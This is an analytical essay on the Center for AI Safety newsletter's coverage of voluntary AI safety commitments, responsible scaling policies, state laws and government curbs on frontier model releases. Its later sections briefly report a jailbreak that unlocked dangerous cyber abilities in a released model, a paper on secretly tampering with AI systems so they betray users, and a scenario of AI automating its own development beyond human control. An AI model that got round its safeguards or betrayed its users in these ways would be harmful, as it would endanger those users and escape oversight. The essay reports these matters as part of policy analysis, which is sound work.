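In February 2025, xAI published a draft of its safety policy and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, shortly before issue 56 came out. The issue does not mention this, although a missed deadline is a plainer failure than either of the changes for which CAIS criticised Anthropic. The difference in treatment is more awkward because CAIS had disclosed in 2023 that it was advising xAI. Other issues that spring may have covered both cases, so this is evidence only about issue 56.

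Anthropic's safety record does not explain the attention it gets. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group critical of AI companies, ranked Anthropic first for safety with a C+ and gave xAI a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has not been uniformly hostile to Anthropic either. In June, it put the company's proposal for a collective slowdown in the subtitle of issue 75.

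A likelier explanation is that Anthropic made more promises than its rivals, and more precise ones. It also keeps a public changelog, so anyone can see what it has removed. Google's rule that the remaining risk must be "acceptable" is so vague that it is hard to show Google has broken it. Judging companies by whether they break their promises tends to favour those that promised little, and CAIS did not warn readers about this when it criticised Anthropic in issues 56 and 69.

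## Why does the newsletter say voluntary commitments are not enough, and does the argument hold?

CAIS's complaints about particular companies support a general argument it made in issue 36 in May 2024, just after the Seoul summit. Later evidence supports its central claim that promises alone are not enough. There is less support for its advice on what safety advocates should do instead.

### The argument of issue 36

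The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first noted that the 16 companies in Seoul had in effect promised to write RSPs, the term CAIS uses for any frontier safety policy. Getting companies to do this had been a main political goal for some advocates, and CAIS thought they would largely have achieved it if the companies followed through.

CAIS accepted RSPs as part of a "defense in depth", in which several imperfect protections back each other up. But nobody can enforce an RSP, so a company can break one "without serious repercussions", and even a well-meaning company is under pressure to make money. CAIS concluded that RSPs did not deserve most of the movement's political energy, and wrote that advocacy for them had brought "diminishing returns" since the White House commitments of 2023.

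CAIS wanted binding law instead. It cited an essay in the Economist by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who drew on their time on OpenAI's board to argue that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. CAIS also saw promise in controlling computing power. AI developers need large numbers of scarce chips, so governments could put legal duties on the companies that design the chips, make them or rent out access to them. This would help governments see who was building powerful models and enforce rules on those developers.

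The newsletter mentions profit in this argument but not competition. It covers competition elsewhere in issue 36, when it summarizes the warning in CAIS's new textbook that companies might rush out unsafe models to keep up with rivals. The difference matters because a company could choose to put safety ahead of profit, but fear of rivals may lead it to loosen its rules even if it cares little about profit. Competition is also the better-documented pressure, since Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

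### How well companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of the 2023 pledge. By then 16 companies had signed it, seven at first and nine later. The researchers turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company has outside experts red-team its models. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

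The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, did worst, with 13%. The table shows the share of tests passed for each commitment.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
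| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

The average for protecting weights is 23% in the results but 17% in the abstract. The figures differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, passes all three tests in one part of the paper and none in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that passed any of the tests. The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

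The 53% average supports CAIS less strongly than it appears to, because the leading developers, which worried CAIS most, did much better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The totals also combine safety measures with broader work for the public benefit. Anthropic lost three points for showing no work on problems such as climate change or on public education about AI, but passed every test on red-teaming and sharing information.

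A company could fail a test without breaking its promise, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of what they did. They also have good reason to keep some security arrangements secret. These explanations are less convincing for rewards to people who report flaws, since such rewards work only if people know about them, yet eight companies failed both tests on these rewards.

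A pass also doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but such reports also help sell the models. Wang and colleagues gave credit even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the pledge. Meta, for example, passed the test on protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

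The study's biggest limit as evidence on CAIS's argument is that the White House commitments never required a company to hold back a profitable model. High scores on them are therefore little evidence of whether a company would keep an RSP once that became expensive. The few individual cases that bear on this are mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026.

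No comparable study scores companies on the Seoul commitments. The closest is METR's December 2025 comparison, which counted 20 signatories, including four that had joined since the summit, and 12 developers with published policies. Six of the original 16 signatories were not among those 12: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the 12 policies, nine set capability thresholds and eight specified when the company would stop developing a model. METR records what the policies contain but does not score whether companies follow them.

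CAIS was therefore too generous in treating the Seoul commitments as RSPs for 16 companies, though it added the condition that the companies follow through. The missing policies support its point about enforcement, because a company that published no policy had not broken any law.

### Had advocacy for RSPs run its course?

CAIS did not measure the "diminishing returns" it claimed, and its own earlier coverage counts against the claim. Between July 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published policies with the red lines and predetermined responses that CAIS had found missing from the White House commitments. Advocates were therefore making progress in the period when CAIS thought their returns were falling.

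The claim is more convincing as a forecast. Once the leading developers had policies, persuading a seventeenth company to sign would achieve less than persuading the first three. But METR's count shows that the existing signatories still had a lot left to do, and pressing them to do it would have been a reasonable use of advocates' time.

CAIS could have made a different argument for moving beyond voluntary commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published full policies, warned that such policies could make developers look responsible and so make regulation seem less urgent. If so, each success for RSP advocates would make binding law harder to pass.

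### What lawmakers took from the policies

The Federation nevertheless defended the policies as "net-positive". Nobody had a sound way to measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, and it thought the developers of the most capable models had to start this work. Regulators might impose their own thresholds later. This is the best reply to CAIS, because the Federation treats voluntary policies as a trial run for law rather than a substitute for it.

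Events have largely supported the argument that voluntary commitments are not enough. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law has been in force since January 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. GovAI describes the companies' policies as a foundation for both laws, so advocacy for responsible scaling policies achieved more than CAIS's 2024 verdict implied.

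The laws also support CAIS's view that promises need legal force. SB 53 requires companies to "comply with" their own policies, which addresses the complaint in issue 36 that companies can ignore them.

But each developer still writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds. A month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it. Companies can also keep their legal frameworks separate from their better-known policies, as OpenAI does. The penalties are small, too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer the law covers. California and New York have made companies' plans public and partly enforceable, but have not decided how safe a model must be.

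In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) mentioned this legislation in short news items. *AISN #76*, from July, mentions the RAISE Act only because its author, Alex Bores, had lost a Democratic primary in New York after super PACs with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily on the race. The previous issue reported on a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of frontier developers but override local laws on AI development. That issue did not mention that these laws could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

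### Can companies improve their rules faster than legislators?

A company can revise its policy whenever it learns something, while a statute may take years to change. The Federation of American Scientists worried that developers bound by very precise rules would "check the boxes" even after the rules had become obsolete. CAIS's proposal to control computing power has the same problem. The Federation suggested that only developers using more than about 10^26 calculations to train a model should need a policy, but it expected that threshold to change as developers found more efficient methods. Over time, a law that fixed the number would miss dangerous models trained with fewer calculations.

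Companies can weaken their rules just as quickly, as Anthropic did with its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. The Federation had also cited Anthropic's promise to pause as a "costly signal" that the company was serious, but Anthropic later withdrew the promise. A promise is weaker evidence of seriousness if the company can withdraw it before having to act on it.

Outside auditors might combine flexibility with some discipline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors, with secure access to confidential information, check companies against standards and help update those standards. Companies would then stop "grading their own homework", and oversight would not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and agility. As Stan reported, the companies that signed the White House Accord have already agreed to hire auditors.

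The industry also wants to help write the standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they planned to launch it without government oversight. But a federal agency supervises the brokers' regulator, and the law requires most brokers to join it. Without that supervision and required membership, an AI company that disliked the standards could leave.

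### Can one company hold back alone?

In June 2026, Anthropic again argued against pausing alone in an essay called *When AI builds itself*, which the Center for AI Safety covered in *AISN #75*. Anthropic described three possible futures: AI progress levels off, AI speeds up research under human oversight, or AI fully automates its own development, in which case people could lose control of the technology. The company wrote that the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but indicated that it would not pause alone. It argued that a slowdown would need worldwide coordination, because otherwise the "least cautious" developers would catch up.

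This defence supports much of CAIS's case. If stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, separate promises to stop will fail when they matter most, and a common rule has to bind all the competitors. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar point by comparing AI with climate change, where the danger comes from total emissions and one company's restraint does little.

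It also shows that CAIS's remedy in issue 36 was incomplete. A national law can stop companies in one country from undercutting each other, but it can't stop foreign rivals from undercutting them. Chip controls might reach further, because developers abroad need chips too, but they would require cooperation from the countries that make the chips.

Anthropic's condition is convenient for the company, which can keep building until there is worldwide agreement, and that may never come. CAIS wrote in issue 75 that companies were racing to automate research even though they recognised the danger. It did not say whether Anthropic should pause alone or what kind of agreement would be enough.

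### Did CAIS's position move in 2026?

The main story in issue 75 covered a case in which the US government had already intervened. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it suspended Fable for everyone.

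Anthropic objected to the order but said, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, halt almost all new releases. In *American Government Takes Down Claude*, thezvi quotes another passage, in which Anthropic said it had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, despite "real costs for us with customers". This is a small example of a company accepting a commercial cost for safety.

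CAIS was more sympathetic to the government. It pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version of Fable without strict safeguards too dangerous to release publicly, and reasoned that Fable might pose much the same risk if people could easily get round the safeguards. The argument is fair, but it depends on how easy the jailbreak was, and Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak gave attackers no more help than other public models.

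The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on a system to detect and block jailbreaks. The government had also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Both companies asked for a more predictable procedure. In issue 76, the Center for AI Safety predicted that government involvement in frontier releases "will be the norm".

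CAIS had moved from calling for government power in 2024 to describing its use, and it expected more intervention. It suggested in issue 75 that a government willing to block a model might also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. But in the interventions of June 2026, the order against Fable rested on export controls and OpenAI was responding to a request, so neither was the kind of binding safety law that CAIS had asked for.

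They were also hard for outsiders to judge. In issue 75, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) noted that officials had reportedly told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House commitments because the public could not check what companies had done, and unpublished government evaluations have the same problem. Wang and colleagues also found little evidence comparing voluntary with mandatory AI rules, because both were new. CAIS can show that voluntary commitments leave gaps, but it cannot yet show how much better governments will be at filling them.

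In issue 74, the Center for AI Safety (2026) summarised its own paper on another form of restraint. It argued that rivals could secretly tamper with AI systems to make them betray their users, and that fear of this might deter governments and companies from using AI recklessly. Unlike a law on companies, this fear could also restrain military projects. CAIS had worried in 2023 that corporate commitments would not restrain them. But the deterrent depends on AI systems remaining easy to sabotage, which is itself dangerous.

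Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Such voluntary tests could reveal flaws that a company had missed in its own work. But they would have come after release, and either company could have withdrawn because no law required them.
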